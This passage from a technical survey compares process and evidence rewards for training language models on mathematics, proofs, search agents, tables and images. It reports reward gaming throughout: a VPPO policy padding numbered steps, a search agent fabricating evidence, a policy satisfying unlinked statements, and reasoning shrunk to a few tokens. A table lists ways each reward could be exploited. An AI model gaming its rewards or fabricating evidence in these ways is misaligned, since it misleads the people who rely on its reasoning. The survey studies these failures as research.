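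In VPPO, a response with a right answer earns the usual reward of 1. A response with a wrong answer earns a smaller reward, $\alpha = 0.5$, at the end of the part before its first error, and nothing for what follows. A token's advantage is the reward still to come from that point minus the group's mean, which is calculated by averaging this remaining reward over the tokens of each response and then averaging across responses. VPPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, because the rewards are no longer just 0 or 1 and the division could produce extreme values.

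In the library example, C made three sound steps and then got the sum wrong. If the five steps are equally long, C's average is $0.5 \times 3/5 = 0.3$ and the group mean is $(1 + 1 + 0.3 + 0)/4 = 0.575$. The tokens in C's first three steps get $0.5 - 0.575 = -0.075$, and the tokens after them get $-0.575$. With an answer-only reward and the same normalisation, every token in C would get $-0.5$. VPPO therefore barely penalises the sound steps, and for models that already follow instructions well it raises any negative value on those steps to zero. If all four rollouts had failed in the way C did, the sound steps would get $+0.2$ and the rest $-0.3$, whereas ordinary GRPO would get no training signal from the group.

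B, the lucky answer, gets $+0.425$, the same as A. VPPO does not check the reasoning behind a right answer, so it can help a policy solve more problems but does not directly discourage reaching right answers by luck.

Liu and colleagues trained three models on problems from MATH. They compared VPPO with GRPO and with two other ways of using step information, both of which reduce it to one score per response. The first averages the PRM's step scores and mixes the result with the answer score. The second gives a response with a wrong answer partial credit based on its share of sound steps. The table shows average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks, with 16 attempts per question.

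| Model | GRPO, answer only | Averaged step scores | Partial credit | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7% | 31.8% | 32.4% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6% | 35.2% | 35.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, instruction-tuned | 42.9% | 39.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% |

VPPO scored 1.4 to 1.9 points higher than GRPO and made each training step about a tenth longer. Training with averaged step scores left every model worse than training with plain GRPO, so adding a PRM in the most obvious way may use extra compute and produce a worse model.

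VPPO also raised the share of AIME problems that each model solved at least once in 128 attempts, from 53.3% to 59.9% for the eight-billion-parameter model. In *DeepSeekMath*, reinforcement learning made right answers more frequent but did not increase the range of problems the model could solve. A plausible reason for the difference is that VPPO preserves good openings, so the policy keeps trying approaches that have not yet worked.

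The first version of VPPO used a prompt that asked for numbered steps and rewarded every token before the first bad step. The policy soon exploited this by splitting its work into many tiny steps, which put more text before the mistake. Liu and colleagues then stopped rewarding the last part of that text, a stretch as long as the question. This removed most of the inflation and improved accuracy, but they acknowledge that the length of the unrewarded stretch is a rule of thumb and that the method still depends on the numbering.

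### Grading whole proofs

Checking the final answer doesn't work when the task is to prove a theorem, because the proof is the answer. DeepSeek returned to learned scorers to grade proofs in late 2025. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier that reads a whole proof, lists its faults and scores it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound apart from minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed.

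To train the verifier, they collected 17,503 competition problems that call for proofs, had a model write candidate proofs, and asked mathematicians to grade a sample. The verifier's reward was 1 minus the distance between its grade and the mathematician's, provided its output followed the required format. Like any answer-only reward, this can reward faulty reasoning, because a verifier can give a bad proof the right grade while listing faults that don't exist.

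Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the faults the verifier reported were real and justified its grade. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average score for the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its grades stayed as accurate as before. Because the meta-verifier supplied these scores as well as part of the training reward, the rise may overstate the improvement.

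The policy that writes the proofs must also grade its own work in the same format. With GRPO, it maximises

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1 - |s' - s|\big)\,m,$$

where $s$ is the verifier's grade for the proof, $s'$ is the grade the policy gives itself, and $m$ is the meta-verification score of its self-assessment. A response in the wrong format earns nothing. The table shows the most a policy can earn in each case, with $m = 1$.

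| Verifier's grade | Policy's own grade | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

When a proof fails, the policy earns some reward only if it reports the failure. Before this training, the model tended to label its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found errors in them. The bonus for reporting an error is small enough that the policy earns more by fixing it.

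As the policy improves, its mistakes become harder to find, so the verifier has to improve too. Shao and colleagues ran the verifier many times on each new proof and had the meta-verifier check the reported faults. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the reports that gave the lowest grade, the proof received that grade. If no run found a genuine fault, it received 1. Unclear cases were sent to experts or discarded. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human grading entirely, and spot checks showed that its labels agreed well with expert judgment. It addresses DeepSeek's earlier complaint about retraining by largely removing the human labour, though it still requires the computation.

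Mathematicians graded the finished model's best proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. For the hardest problems, it started with a pool of 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times, and refined the pool for up to 16 rounds. The results therefore reflect a great deal of computation after training as well as the reward. They show that a policy can learn from a learned verifier at this scale without ruining its mathematics, but not how much the reward contributed, because there was no version trained on a different reward for comparison.

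### Finer scores or better scorers

Most of these experiments changed two things at once. The rubric reward replaced an answer check with a graded score and also introduced information from Gemini. In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating the two by changing the source of the reward while keeping the policy and training method fixed.

They took problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and rewrote them as everyday word problems with nothing that looks like programming. Each problem still had a working program that solved it. They inserted probes in that program to record its intermediate values, which became checkpoints. A response that gets $k$ of $K$ checkpoints right earns $k/K$. For the library question, a program might record the opening stock, the purchases, the withdrawals and the total, and C would earn 3/4. The checkpoints come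 from running code, so the reference values contain no labelling errors.

They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on about 10,000 such problems. The other rewards were a right-or-wrong check of the answer and two learned PRMs. One PRM was trained on PRM800K, the human step labels from *Let's Verify Step by Step*, and the other, Math-Shepherd, on automatic labels. The table shows average accuracy on three groups of benchmarks.

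| Reward | General reasoning | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.2% | 66.7% | 44.6% |
| Right or wrong answer | 63.8% | 69.4% | 48.0% |
| Execution checkpoints | 65.2% | 70.5% | 47.5% |
| PRM800K | 61.4% | 67.4% | 45.2% |
| Math-Shepherd | 62.1% | 65.3% | 46.0% |

Checkpoints raised the mathematics score by 1.1 points over the simple answer check. About three quarters of that gain comes from the AIME, where a single question moves the score by several points. Zhang and colleagues emphasise a larger gain of 3.8 points, which is measured against the untrained model. On code, the checkpoints did slightly worse than the answer check. Both learned PRMs did worse than the answer check in all three groups, and Math-Shepherd left the model worse at mathematics than it had been before training.

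The comparison puts the PRMs at a disadvantage because they had learned to score ordinary mathematical derivations, and here they had to score stories built around algorithms. Their failure shows mainly that a PRM can be unreliable on material unlike its training data. A PRM trained on solutions to these same problems might have done much better. Still, the two learned PRMs and the checkpoints all score intermediate work, and their results in mathematics differed by up to 5.2 points, while the best of them beat a plain answer check by only about one point. In this experiment, the scorer's accuracy mattered far more than whether it scored intermediate work or only the final answer.

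The other comparisons mostly agree. Uesato and colleagues got nearly all the benefit of step feedback from a scorer trained only on answers, because its judgments happened to match whether the steps were sound. The rubric scorer and the verifier in *DeepSeekMath-V2* each give one grade to an entire solution, with no step scores. They still address faulty reasoning more directly than the averaged step scores that limited the performance of all three of Liu and colleagues' models.

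VPPO is the best evidence that scoring steps has some value of its own. The partial-credit baseline also rewards a wrong answer for its correct steps, but it spreads the credit over the whole response, and it did worse than VPPO on every model. Placing the credit before the mistake seems to add between 1.7 and 3 points, at least when the PRM only has to find that mistake. A cleaner test would use an exact checker, such as the execution checkpoints, to train two policies, one given credit for each step at that step and the other given the same total at the end.

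The value of a process reward depends on whether the designer wants right answers or sound reasoning. A good process reward usually raised accuracy by one to five points over a well-run answer-only baseline, and bad ones lowered it. The effects on reasoning were larger. Uesato and colleagues saw flawed solutions fall by nearly half, and Mang and colleagues saw miracle steps fall by 71%, but these measurements also depend most on who judges the reasoning.

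## Training comparisons in search, documents and tables

Unlike mathematics problems, questions about a document, a database or the web depend on outside material, but a model can often answer them from memory or by guessing. *SOAR* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a search agent, a language model that can query a search engine. The agent had to find where France and the United States signed the Louisiana Purchase in 1803. Its search returned three passages that covered the price, the date and the ratification but not the place. The agent still wrote that it knew from the search results that the signing took place in Paris.

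Paris is correct only by luck, so an answer-only reward gives this reasoning full credit. Huang and colleagues call such reasoning *evidence fabrication*. It does more harm when the model's memory is wrong. Asked which of two films came out first, the agent found a date for only one, made up 1978 for the other, and gave the wrong answer.

### Labelling what the model remembers

SOAR changes how the agent works as well as its reward. Each time the agent writes a query, a search engine returns the three best passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The same model also lists what it remembers as short factual sentences, working in a separate context that contains the query but none of the reasoning so far. The agent then sees the passages labelled "external" and the recalled sentences labelled "internal". It can search up to five times, and before it answers, it must declare which source the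 answer comes from.

A program compares the answer with the declared source by exact matching. Let $A$ be 1 if the answer is right, $F$ be 1 if the response has the required format, and $M$ be 1 if the answer matches the declared source. Each is otherwise 0, and the reward is

$$r = A + 0.2F + 0.1M.$$

As with other small weights under GRPO, the 0.1 on $M$ matters most when all the answers in a group are right. SOAR samples five rollouts per question. If all five are right and three match their declared source, those three get an advantage of +0.82 and the other two get −1.22. The effect is much weaker in a mixed group. If two answers are wrong and match nothing, and two of the three right answers match, the matching answers get +0.88 and the other right answer gets +0.69.

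The agent earns the match reward for labelling its source honestly, whichever source it used. An agent that answers "Paris" from memory earns the full reward by declaring "internal", as long as "Paris" appears in the sentences it recalled. The check is probably also weak on comparison questions, because a film's title will usually appear in the search results whether or not its release date does. A match on the title is therefore little evidence that the agent compared the dates.

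Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with three and seven billion parameters on the Natural Questions and HotpotQA question sets, and tested them on these and five others. The smaller model gave exactly the right answer 41.4% of the time on average, compared with 37.2% for Search-R1, an earlier search agent, and 38.6% for the best competitor. The larger model scored 44.8%, compared with 42.5% for its best competitor.

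The smaller model's clearest gains came on questions that need facts from several documents. It scored 41.9% on 2WikiMultihopQA and 18.7% on MuSiQue, while the best competing scores were 36.9% and 16.0%. On Natural Questions it scored 45.9%, which was 6.6 points above Search-R1 but just below the 46.4% scored by IKEA, an agent that learns when to rely on memory and when to search. Knowing when to search may be enough if a single passage can answer the question.

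### How much of the gain comes from the reward

To measure fabrication, Huang and colleagues had a stronger language model judge whether the reasoning or the answer depended on the information available to the agent. People who checked 200 of its decisions agreed with 197. For the smaller model, the table shows the effects of the new workflow and the new reward separately. Accuracy is the average over four sets of questions that require several documents to answer.

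| Agent | Accuracy | Fabrication, right answers | Fabrication, wrong answers | Fabrication, all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 29.4% | 7.6% | 24.1% | 16.1% |
| New workflow, no match reward | 31.9% | 2.8% | 10.8% | 6.8% |
| New workflow and match reward | 33.3% | 1.3% | 6.9% | 4.1% |

The workflow accounts for more than three quarters of the fall in fabrication and 2.5 of the 3.9 points gained in accuracy, although Huang and colleagues describe the reward as the main driver of faithful reasoning. The accuracy gain from the reward came mostly from 2WikiMultihopQA, where it added 3.1 points, while the score on MuSiQue fell slightly.

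Part of the workflow's effect may come from how the judge identifies fabrication. The judge is instructed to check whether the reasoning depends on facts in the information block, which under the new workflow also includes facts the model recalled. The same fact from memory could therefore count as fabricated in Search-R1 and as grounded in SOAR. Both versions of SOAR have this block, so the fall from 6.8% to 4.1% is the safer estimate of what an evidence reward can do, and among correct answers the reward halved fabrication.

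Huang and colleagues also tried to teach the agents to distrust their search results. They took training questions that the model could answer from memory, 5% of the total, and replaced the correct passages with misleading ones. On these questions, an agent earned the reward by ignoring what it had found. Search-R1's fabrication rate rose from 16.1% to 18.2%, and SOAR's from 4.1% to 4.4%. Average accuracy fell by 3.9 points for Search-R1 and 1.9 for SOAR. This is evidence that SOAR is robust to noisy retrieval, but they did not repeat the test with the workflow alone, so the reward may contribute little to that robustness.

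### Grounding under an answer-only reward

By the α and β theorem, rewarding only the answer should discourage fabrication if fabrication leads to wrong answers more often than grounded reasoning does. Judging by the figures for Search-R1, roughly a quarter of its answers with fabricated evidence were right, compared with about half of the rest. But the theorem applies to attempts at the same question, and this gap may exist because agents fabricate more on hard questions.

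Kwok, Lin and Luo (2027) ran a more direct test in *DataTrace*, planting faults in database pipelines and asking agents to find them. In one pipeline, an exchange-rate table supplies the previous day's rates. The error passes through the payments and revenue tables to a dashboard, which shows daily revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million. The agent must name the exchange-rate table as the cause.

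Kwok and colleagues planted the fault, so they know which objects an agent should inspect, and the software records which ones it opens. *Evidence recall* is the share of the relevant objects that the agent opened. They call a right answer unsupported if its evidence recall is below one half. In the example, an agent that opens all three tables has a recall of 1. An agent that names the right table after opening only one has a recall of 0.33, so its answer is unsupported.

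They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO, using twelve rollouts per task. They gave each correct answer a fixed reward plus a bonus that rose with evidence recall, and penalized the agent for blaming a planted decoy. For one type of fault, a renamed column, they also trained the model with a reward for correctness alone.

| Training on renamed columns | Unsupported share of right answers | Evidence recall |
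|---|---|---|
| None | 62.2% | 42.6% |
| Answer-only reward | 29.2% | 58.9% |
| Answer and evidence reward | 20.8% | 62.5% |

The answer-only reward achieved about four fifths of the improvement. The remaining fifth slightly overstates the benefit of the evidence reward, because the bonus and the measure of success both use evidence recall.

Across several types of fault, supervised training on recorded investigations raised the share of right answers that were unsupported from 16.3% to 52.1% and cut accuracy from 29.2% to 17.1%. GRPO with the evidence bonus instead lowered the unsupported share to 5.4% and raised accuracy to 36.7%. Kwok and colleagues suggest that a model that explores for itself during training tends to learn that grounded investigations succeed more often.

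The evidence bonus can only help if some right answers are grounded and others aren't. A renamed column usually triggers an error message that includes the column's name, so an agent can identify the cause without opening the relevant tables. In the groups that Kwok and colleagues sampled, only about half of the right answers to these faults were grounded, and 12 of 36 groups contained both grounded and unsupported right answers. Duplicate keys and missing values could not be diagnosed this way. All 60 right answers to those faults were already grounded, so the bonus could not improve them.

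The bonus also fails if the model never shows the rewarded behaviour. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model could find renamed columns but almost never inspected the evidence when it did so. Two rounds of training left its unsupported share essentially unchanged.

A more basic weakness of evidence recall is that an agent can open a table without using it. To test for this, Kwok and colleagues blanked out each relevant object as an agent opened it. The agent changed its answer in only 2 of the 17 cases where it had previously given a grounded, correct answer. It may have found the same facts elsewhere, and this was a small pilot with one model, but the result is a reason to read "grounded" in these experiments as "looked in the right places".

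### When answer-only training teaches shortcuts

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, found that answer-only training made web-search agents less thorough. The questions combined many clues about unknown people, places and things. During answer-only training, the agents made fewer and fewer searches and learned to guess from the last few clues without checking the others. On test questions with about ten clues each, a 30-billion-parameter agent backed up 4.5 clues per question with linked evidence before this training and 4.0 after it.

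Their remedy, C-GRPO, begins with a language model that splits each training question into single statements, with a blank for each unknown. Another model then finds the name that the agent's final response gives to each unknown, and checks whether the cited web pages support each completed statement. Finally, a program keeps only the supported statements that connect to the answer through shared names.

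Suppose the answer is a novelist whose brother designed a bridge that opened in 1932. One statement is that the novelist has a certain brother, and another is that this brother designed the bridge. An agent that can't find the brother could name any engineer who designed a bridge that opened in 1932 and cite a page that supports the second statement. The connection check rejects this because no supported statement links the engineer to the novelist.

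Let $C$ be the share of statements that pass all the checks, $C_{\max}$ the highest such share in the group, and $A$ the answer score. The reward is

$$r = (1-w)A + wA\,\frac{C}{C_{\max}},$$

with $w = 0.3$. If the best response in the group supports eight of ten statements and another right answer supports four, they earn 1 and 0.85. A wrong answer earns nothing.

Zhang and colleagues compared C-GRPO with answer-only GRPO and with E-GRPO, which gives an agent partial credit for the unknowns it identified when its answer is wrong. They trained the agents with a limit of 64,000 tokens per attempt and tested them at that limit and at twice that limit. The table gives average accuracy on four web-search benchmarks.

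| Training | 4B model, 64k tokens | 4B model, 128k tokens | 30B model, 64k tokens | 30B model, 128k tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 22.8% | 30.3% | 29.3% | 37.6% |
| Answer-only GRPO | 27.8% | 28.7% | 35.6% | 37.0% |
| E-GRPO | 28.5% | 30.5% | 33.7% | 38.4% |
| C-GRPO | 32.8% | 36.6% | 38.2% | 43.0% |

With the shorter limit, answer-only training improved both models. With the longer one, it left them slightly worse than they had been after supervised training, because they no longer used the extra room to check their answers. C-GRPO beat answer-only training in every column, and by a wider margin with the longer limit. Its agents searched more as training went on, and the larger one supported an average of 5.2 clues.

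The token limit may also explain why answer-only training improved grounding for Kwok and colleagues but reduced it here. An attempt that ran over the limit earned nothing, even if it was on the way to the right answer. Thorough searches are longer, so the limit lowered their success rate during training and made guessing from a few clues relatively more rewarding. In the theorem's terms, the limit lowered α. If this is right, a looser limit might recover some of C-GRPO's advantage without any evidence reward, but Zhang and colleagues did not test a looser limit.

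The weight on the evidence score needed tuning. For the four-billion-parameter model with the longer limit, average accuracy was 28.7% with a weight of 0, 30.8% with 0.1, 36.6% with 0.3 and 32.4% with 0.5.

### What each reward pays for

Evidence rewards differ in how much of the evidence an agent must find. Han, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Can David Beat Goliath?*, describe a reward from 2025, used in version 0.3 of Search-R1, for retrieving the document that contains the answer. One successful search is enough to earn it, even if the question needs several documents. (Huang and colleagues used the same version as their baseline. If they kept its retrieval reward, their comparison was not with a purely answer-only agent.)

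Published scores provide no evidence that rewarding a single document improves accuracy. At seven billion parameters, Search-R1 with this reward averaged 33.6% on four sets of multi-document questions, while a model that another team trained with plain GRPO averaged 36.4%. The teams used different training set-ups, so the lower score is not evidence that the reward reduced accuracy.

Han and colleagues propose DAVID-GRPO, which rewards the agent for retrieving supporting documents and for answering correctly. The reward is $0.5C + 0.5A$, where $C$ is the share of the supporting documents that the agent retrieved at any point and $A$ is the score for its answer. With two supporting documents, an agent that finds one and answers correctly receives 0.75. An agent receives 0.5 if it answers correctly from memory without retrieving either document, or if it retrieves both but answers incorrectly.

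This method also produces evidence labels without human annotation. Han and colleagues follow a chain of links between Wikipedia pages and have a small language model write a question that can be answered only with every page in the chain, so those pages serve as the labeled supporting documents. Agents trained on 4,000 of these questions scored within 1.6 points, on average, of agents trained on 5,276 questions with human annotations.

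Rewards can be more precise for tables. In *MERIT*, Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to answer questions about pictures of tables and to cite each cell it uses by row, column and value. The evidence score is the F1 between the cited cells and a reference list, and a citation counts as correct only if the row, column and value are all right.

| Method | What earns the evidence reward | How a policy could earn it without sound reasoning |
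|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 v0.3 | Retrieving the document that contains the answer | Stop after one hit and guess the rest |
| DAVID-GRPO | Retrieving a larger share of the supporting documents | Search widely and ignore the results |
| DataTrace training | Opening more of the relevant objects, if the answer is right | Open everything |
| MERIT | Citing the reference cells | Cite the right cells, then reason from something else |
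| SOAR | Giving an answer that matches the declared source | Declare "internal" and answer from memory |
| C-GRPO | Citing pages that support linked statements, if the answer is right | Cite facts about unrelated people or things |

Zhang and colleagues saw the last of these hacks in practice. When they removed the connection check, the policy learned to satisfy isolated statements with names unrelated to the answer, and average accuracy fell from 36.6% to 31.9%. They also count at most 20 cited pages per response to stop the agent from padding its citations. The other entries in the right-hand column follow from how each reward works, and the experiments do not show how often policies learn them.

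DAVID-GRPO and DataTrace's training reward are the most vulnerable to padding, because they reward recall and don't penalize irrelevant material. Han and colleagues found that 28% of the documents their trained agent retrieved for HotpotQA were relevant, compared with about 40% for two competing methods. But only 9.8% of the agent's searches came after it had found all the supporting documents, so most of the extra searching was for documents it still needed. The limit on tokens and searches also makes padding less attractive than it was in the access-control experiments, where citing another feature took only a few words.

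The designs also differ on whether to reward good evidence when the answer is wrong. When Zhang and colleagues gave the evidence reward to every response, average accuracy fell to 27.1%, lower than with answer-only training. Early in training, many groups contained few right answers, so wrong answers with decent citations scored above the group's average and GRPO reinforced them. DAVID-GRPO also rewards evidence in wrong answers, and it worked. Its agents began with almost no ability to search, so finding documents was progress in itself, whereas supervised training had already taught Zhang and colleagues' agents to search. Rewarding evidence in failed attempts therefore seems most useful early on, for a policy that rarely finds any.

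### When better evidence raises accuracy

Jiang and colleagues ran the cleanest test of how an evidence reward affects accuracy, because they started each run from the same model and changed only the reward. Average accuracy over five datasets was 85.01% with the answer-only reward and 85.11% with the evidence reward added. A reward for correct calculations raised it to 85.39%, and all the rewards together raised it to 85.45%. The evidence reward raised accuracy by one point on WikiTableQuestions, whose questions take several steps, and lowered it by 0.7 points on InfoTabs, which asks whether a table supports a claim. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

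The effect was small partly because the model had little left to learn about finding evidence. Before reinforcement learning, it had trained on about 8,000 worked examples that cited the right cells. Also, more of the errors came from reasoning than from bad evidence. Jiang and colleagues sorted 405 of the original model's mistakes, some of them from a separate test with coloured cells. About two fifths came from misperceiving the table: 83 from missing or mistaking a colour, 57 from misreading or missing a cell, and 27 from taking a value from the wrong row, column or header. Another 199 came from faulty reasoning about the right evidence. Their test measured only accuracy, so the evidence reward may still have improved the citations.

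The evidence reward made a larger difference to the small agents that Han and colleagues trained. They wanted a method that would work on four consumer graphics cards, which limited them to about six rollouts per question. Under that limit, small agents trained by other methods tended to stop searching. One competing method produced a 1.5-billion-parameter agent that never searched, and Search-R1 averaged about half a search per question. These agents lacked the facts they needed, so finding more evidence could improve their answers.

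With the answer-only reward, Han and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter agent averaged 16.5% on six sets of multi-document questions. Adding the evidence reward raised the average to 20.0%, and also restarting the most promising attempt from its last useful search raised it to 22.0%. The final agent made about three searches per question and found all the supporting documents for 31.6% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 6.7% for Search-R1.

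The evidence reward could not start this process by itself. Han and colleagues mixed four example searches from a stronger agent into the early GRPO groups. Without these examples, the agent scored zero on every benchmark, even with the evidence reward. Like the 14-billion-parameter model in *DataTrace*, it never produced the behaviour the reward was meant to strengthen.

The complete method's advantage was smaller for a model that already searched. At 1.5 billion parameters, the method scored 22.6% when trained on the automatically written questions, and the best competitor with the same number of rollouts scored 11.9%. At seven billion, where the competitors made about two searches per question, the scores were 37.3% and 33.5%. In both comparisons, the complete method includes the example searches and the restarts as well as the reward.

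An evidence reward is therefore most likely to raise accuracy when missing evidence causes many of the wrong answers, as it did for the small agents and for the web agents that had stopped checking clues. When the model can already answer from memory or from a hint, the reward may change only how it reaches the answer. SOAR's reward halved fabrication among right answers, which doesn't raise accuracy. *DataTrace* reports a similar result for a stronger model, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6. Training on tasks chosen for their unsupported answers raised its accuracy from 58.6% to 60.6% and lowered the unsupported share of its right answers from 13.3% to 13.0%.

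Before paying for labels on the whole training set, a designer can estimate which case applies by sampling a few dozen groups of rollouts and checking the evidence behind the right and wrong answers. If most wrong answers lack evidence that another rollout found, rewarding evidence could improve accuracy. If the right answers differ only in whether they used the source, it can improve grounding. If they all used the source, as with the duplicate keys in *DataTrace*, the answer-only reward is probably enough.

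## Tests on datasets the model was not trained on

The search and table experiments mostly tested models on questions like those in training, or on closely related ones. A reward could improve results on these questions and still make the model worse on other kinds. Even on closely related questions, the gains were uneven. SOAR's match reward helped on one unseen question set and slightly hurt on another.

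A policy usually improves less on unfamiliar data than on familiar data, and that alone is no reason to change the reward. Answer-only training has a drawback if it leaves the policy less accurate on unfamiliar data than before training, or if another reward would have given the same accuracy on familiar data and higher accuracy on unfamiliar data. Checking for either requires accuracy on both kinds of data, before training and after training with each reward, and few experiments report all of these results.

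### Hiding part of an image

*Evidence-RL* (2026) reports the largest advantage for an evidence reward on unfamiliar data. It trains models to answer questions about images, which they can often do from learned patterns without checking the image. In one example, two rollouts gave the answer that a car had four wheels. The first assumed two in front and two behind, while the second identified one in front, two behind and a spare. An answer-only reward would score both the same, but the evidence reward gave the first 0.11 and the second 0.78.

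The method hides the relevant part of the image and measures how much less likely the model's answer becomes. The training images come from COCO, a collection in which people have drawn boxes around objects. The model represents an image as a grid of visual tokens, and the training program replaces those inside the box with the average of the tokens around them. This removes the object and leaves something that resembles its surroundings. For an answer $y$ to a question $q$ about an image $I$, hiding a region $\Omega$ causes a drop of

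$$s(\Omega) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid I, q) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid I_{\setminus\Omega}, q),$$

where $I_{\setminus\Omega}$ is the image with that region hidden.

Damaging any part of an image can make an answer less likely. The program therefore also hides three boxes of the same size elsewhere and compares the drops:

$$m = \tanh\left(\frac{s_{\text{ev}} - \bar{s}}{d}\right).$$

Here $s_{\text{ev}}$ is the drop for the object's box, and $\bar{s}$ and $d$ are the mean and standard deviation of the other three drops. The function tanh squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1. If $A$ is the answer score, the reward is

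$$R = A\,g(m) + 0.1\,m, \qquad g(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tanh\frac{m}{0.2}\right).$$

Suppose the three comparison masks cause drops of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. If hiding the object cuts the answer's probability from 0.8 to 0.2, the drop is 1.39 and $m$ is almost exactly 1. A right answer, with $A = 1$, then earns about 1.1 before any cap on the reward. If hiding the object causes a drop of only 0.15, $m$ is −0.55 and the same right answer earns −0.05. A wrong answer with $A = 0$ and $m = 1$ earns 0.1, which is more. The paper describes correctness as the dominant influence on training, but under this formula a wrong answer that depends on the object can outscore a right one that doesn't. (In practice $A$ is a graded score computed from the model's own probabilities, so the cases are less clear-cut.)

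The score depends on where the evidence is. When the box was around a random object, the average $m$ fell from 0.268 to 0.015. The score is also noisy. On counting questions, hiding the marked object lowered the answer's likelihood more than hiding other regions did only 63% of the time. The boxes mark objects without regard to the question, so the marked object may not be the one that matters for the answer.

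The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model, on 15,314 questions about attributes, counting and spatial relations. To isolate the effect of the reward, they changed it and kept the data, number of steps and trainable weights the same.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Before training | Answer only | Evidence reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CountBench | Counting objects | 80.8% | 89.9% | 93.9% |
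| SpatialEval | Spatial relations | 52.7% | 40.5% | 54.4% |
| HallusionBench | Misleading images | 47.2% | 57.9% | 78.1% |
| VLMsAreBlind | Simple visual details | 46.4% | 72.9% | 73.1% |
| FREAK | Images that defy expectations | 10.0% | 18.7% | 23.1% |
| MathVista | Mathematics with figures | 80.0% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| MMBench | General questions | 88.0% | 79.4% | 88.6% |
| MMMU | University-level questions | 66.2% | 36.0% | 75.7% |
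| ScienceQA | School science | 90.8% | 82.2% | 93.6% |
| Average | | 62.5% | 61.2% | 73.8% |

Answer-only training lowered the average score by 1.24 points, and the evidence reward scored 12.58 points higher than answer-only training. Taken at face value, these results show a trade-off in answer-only training, which made the model better at several visual tasks but worse at general reasoning, while the evidence reward improved both.

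### A weak baseline

Much of the result depends on MMMU, where answer-only training cut accuracy from 66.2% to 36.0%. On the other eight benchmarks, answer-only training raised accuracy by an average of 2.4 points, whereas the average over all nine fell. The evidence reward still led by 9.2 points on those eight, which is most of its lead over all nine.

Spatial questions made up 43% of the training set, so a successful answer-only run should have improved at them too. Instead, its SpatialEval score fell by 12 points. The comparison doesn't report accuracy on new questions of the kind used in training. SpatialEval and CountBench are the closest substitutes, and the run improved only on CountBench. This looks more like a training run that went wrong than a model that learned its training task too narrowly.

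Two details of the training support that interpretation. Responses were limited to 64 tokens, which is too short to work through many MMMU and MathVista questions. Training with the evidence reward used the same limit, so the limit alone cannot explain the gap, but the two rewards may have pushed response length in different directions. The paper's diagnostics also conflict. In one, 95% of answer-only groups had identical rewards, which would leave almost no training signal, while in another, none did.

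The starting scores are odd too. The untrained Qwen3.5-9B scored 47.2% on HallusionBench, far below the 72.9% of the older Qwen3-VL-8B. Qwen3.5-9B's score on VLMsAreBlind matches that of a still older model to two decimal places, which may be a copying error. The full method raised the nine-benchmark average by 11.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B but only 1.3 for Qwen3-VL-8B. Some of the larger gain may therefore come from fixing how Qwen3.5-9B answered rather than from improving its use of evidence.

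In the paper's main comparison, *Evidence-RL* averaged 67.1% on the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, and the best published competitor built on the same base averaged 64.0%. The competitors used different training data, but a three-point lead over models that other teams had tuned is a more believable guide to how much the method helps than a 12.58-point lead over an untuned run.

The researchers' own reward also failed in one version, which measured dependence on the image over the whole reasoning instead of the answer alone. The policy raised the average dependence by dropping words that did not depend on the image, until its reasoning on counting questions had shrunk to 3.6 tokens. When asked how many beds were in a picture, it wrote "The beds" and then 2. This version ended training with more right answers than the standard one (43.4% against 34.2%) but gained slightly less on the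 nine benchmarks (10.6 points against 11.3). Evidence rewards can therefore produce a mild form of the same trade-off.

### Rewarding reasoning that the answer depends on

A model may also settle on an answer early and then write reasoning steps that have no effect on it. *CRoS* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by reordering the steps. If the answer follows from the steps, scrambling them should make that answer less likely.

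Each line of the reasoning $s$ counts as a step. Let $\ell(s)$ be the average log-probability per token of the answer, given the question and the reasoning, according to a frozen copy of the starting model. With two scrambled versions $\tilde{s}^{(1)}$ and $\tilde{s}^{(2)}$, the score is

$$F = \ell(s) - \frac{\ell(\tilde{s}^{(1)}) + \ell(\tilde{s}^{(2)})}{2}.$$

Only right answers receive a bonus. The training program ranks them by $F$ within the group and gives them evenly spaced bonuses from −0.3 for the lowest to +0.3 for the highest, so three right answers get −0.3, 0 and +0.3. A right answer earns 1 before the bonus and at least 0.7 after it. The only other reward is 0.2 for format, so a wrong answer can never score as high as a right one.

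Yu and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on 12,000 puzzles of two types: working out relationships among siblings, friends and colleagues, and filling in missing numbers in a grid. They tested it on new puzzles of the same types and on five unfamiliar types, such as working out which speakers are lying. They also tried older ways of measuring how much the answer depends on the reasoning. Two of these cut the reasoning short and measure how much the answer changes, and another inserts errors into the steps.

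| Reward | Familiar puzzles | Unfamiliar puzzles | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 2.0% | 37.0% | 1,331 |
| Answer only | 34.5% | 41.8% | 1,890 |
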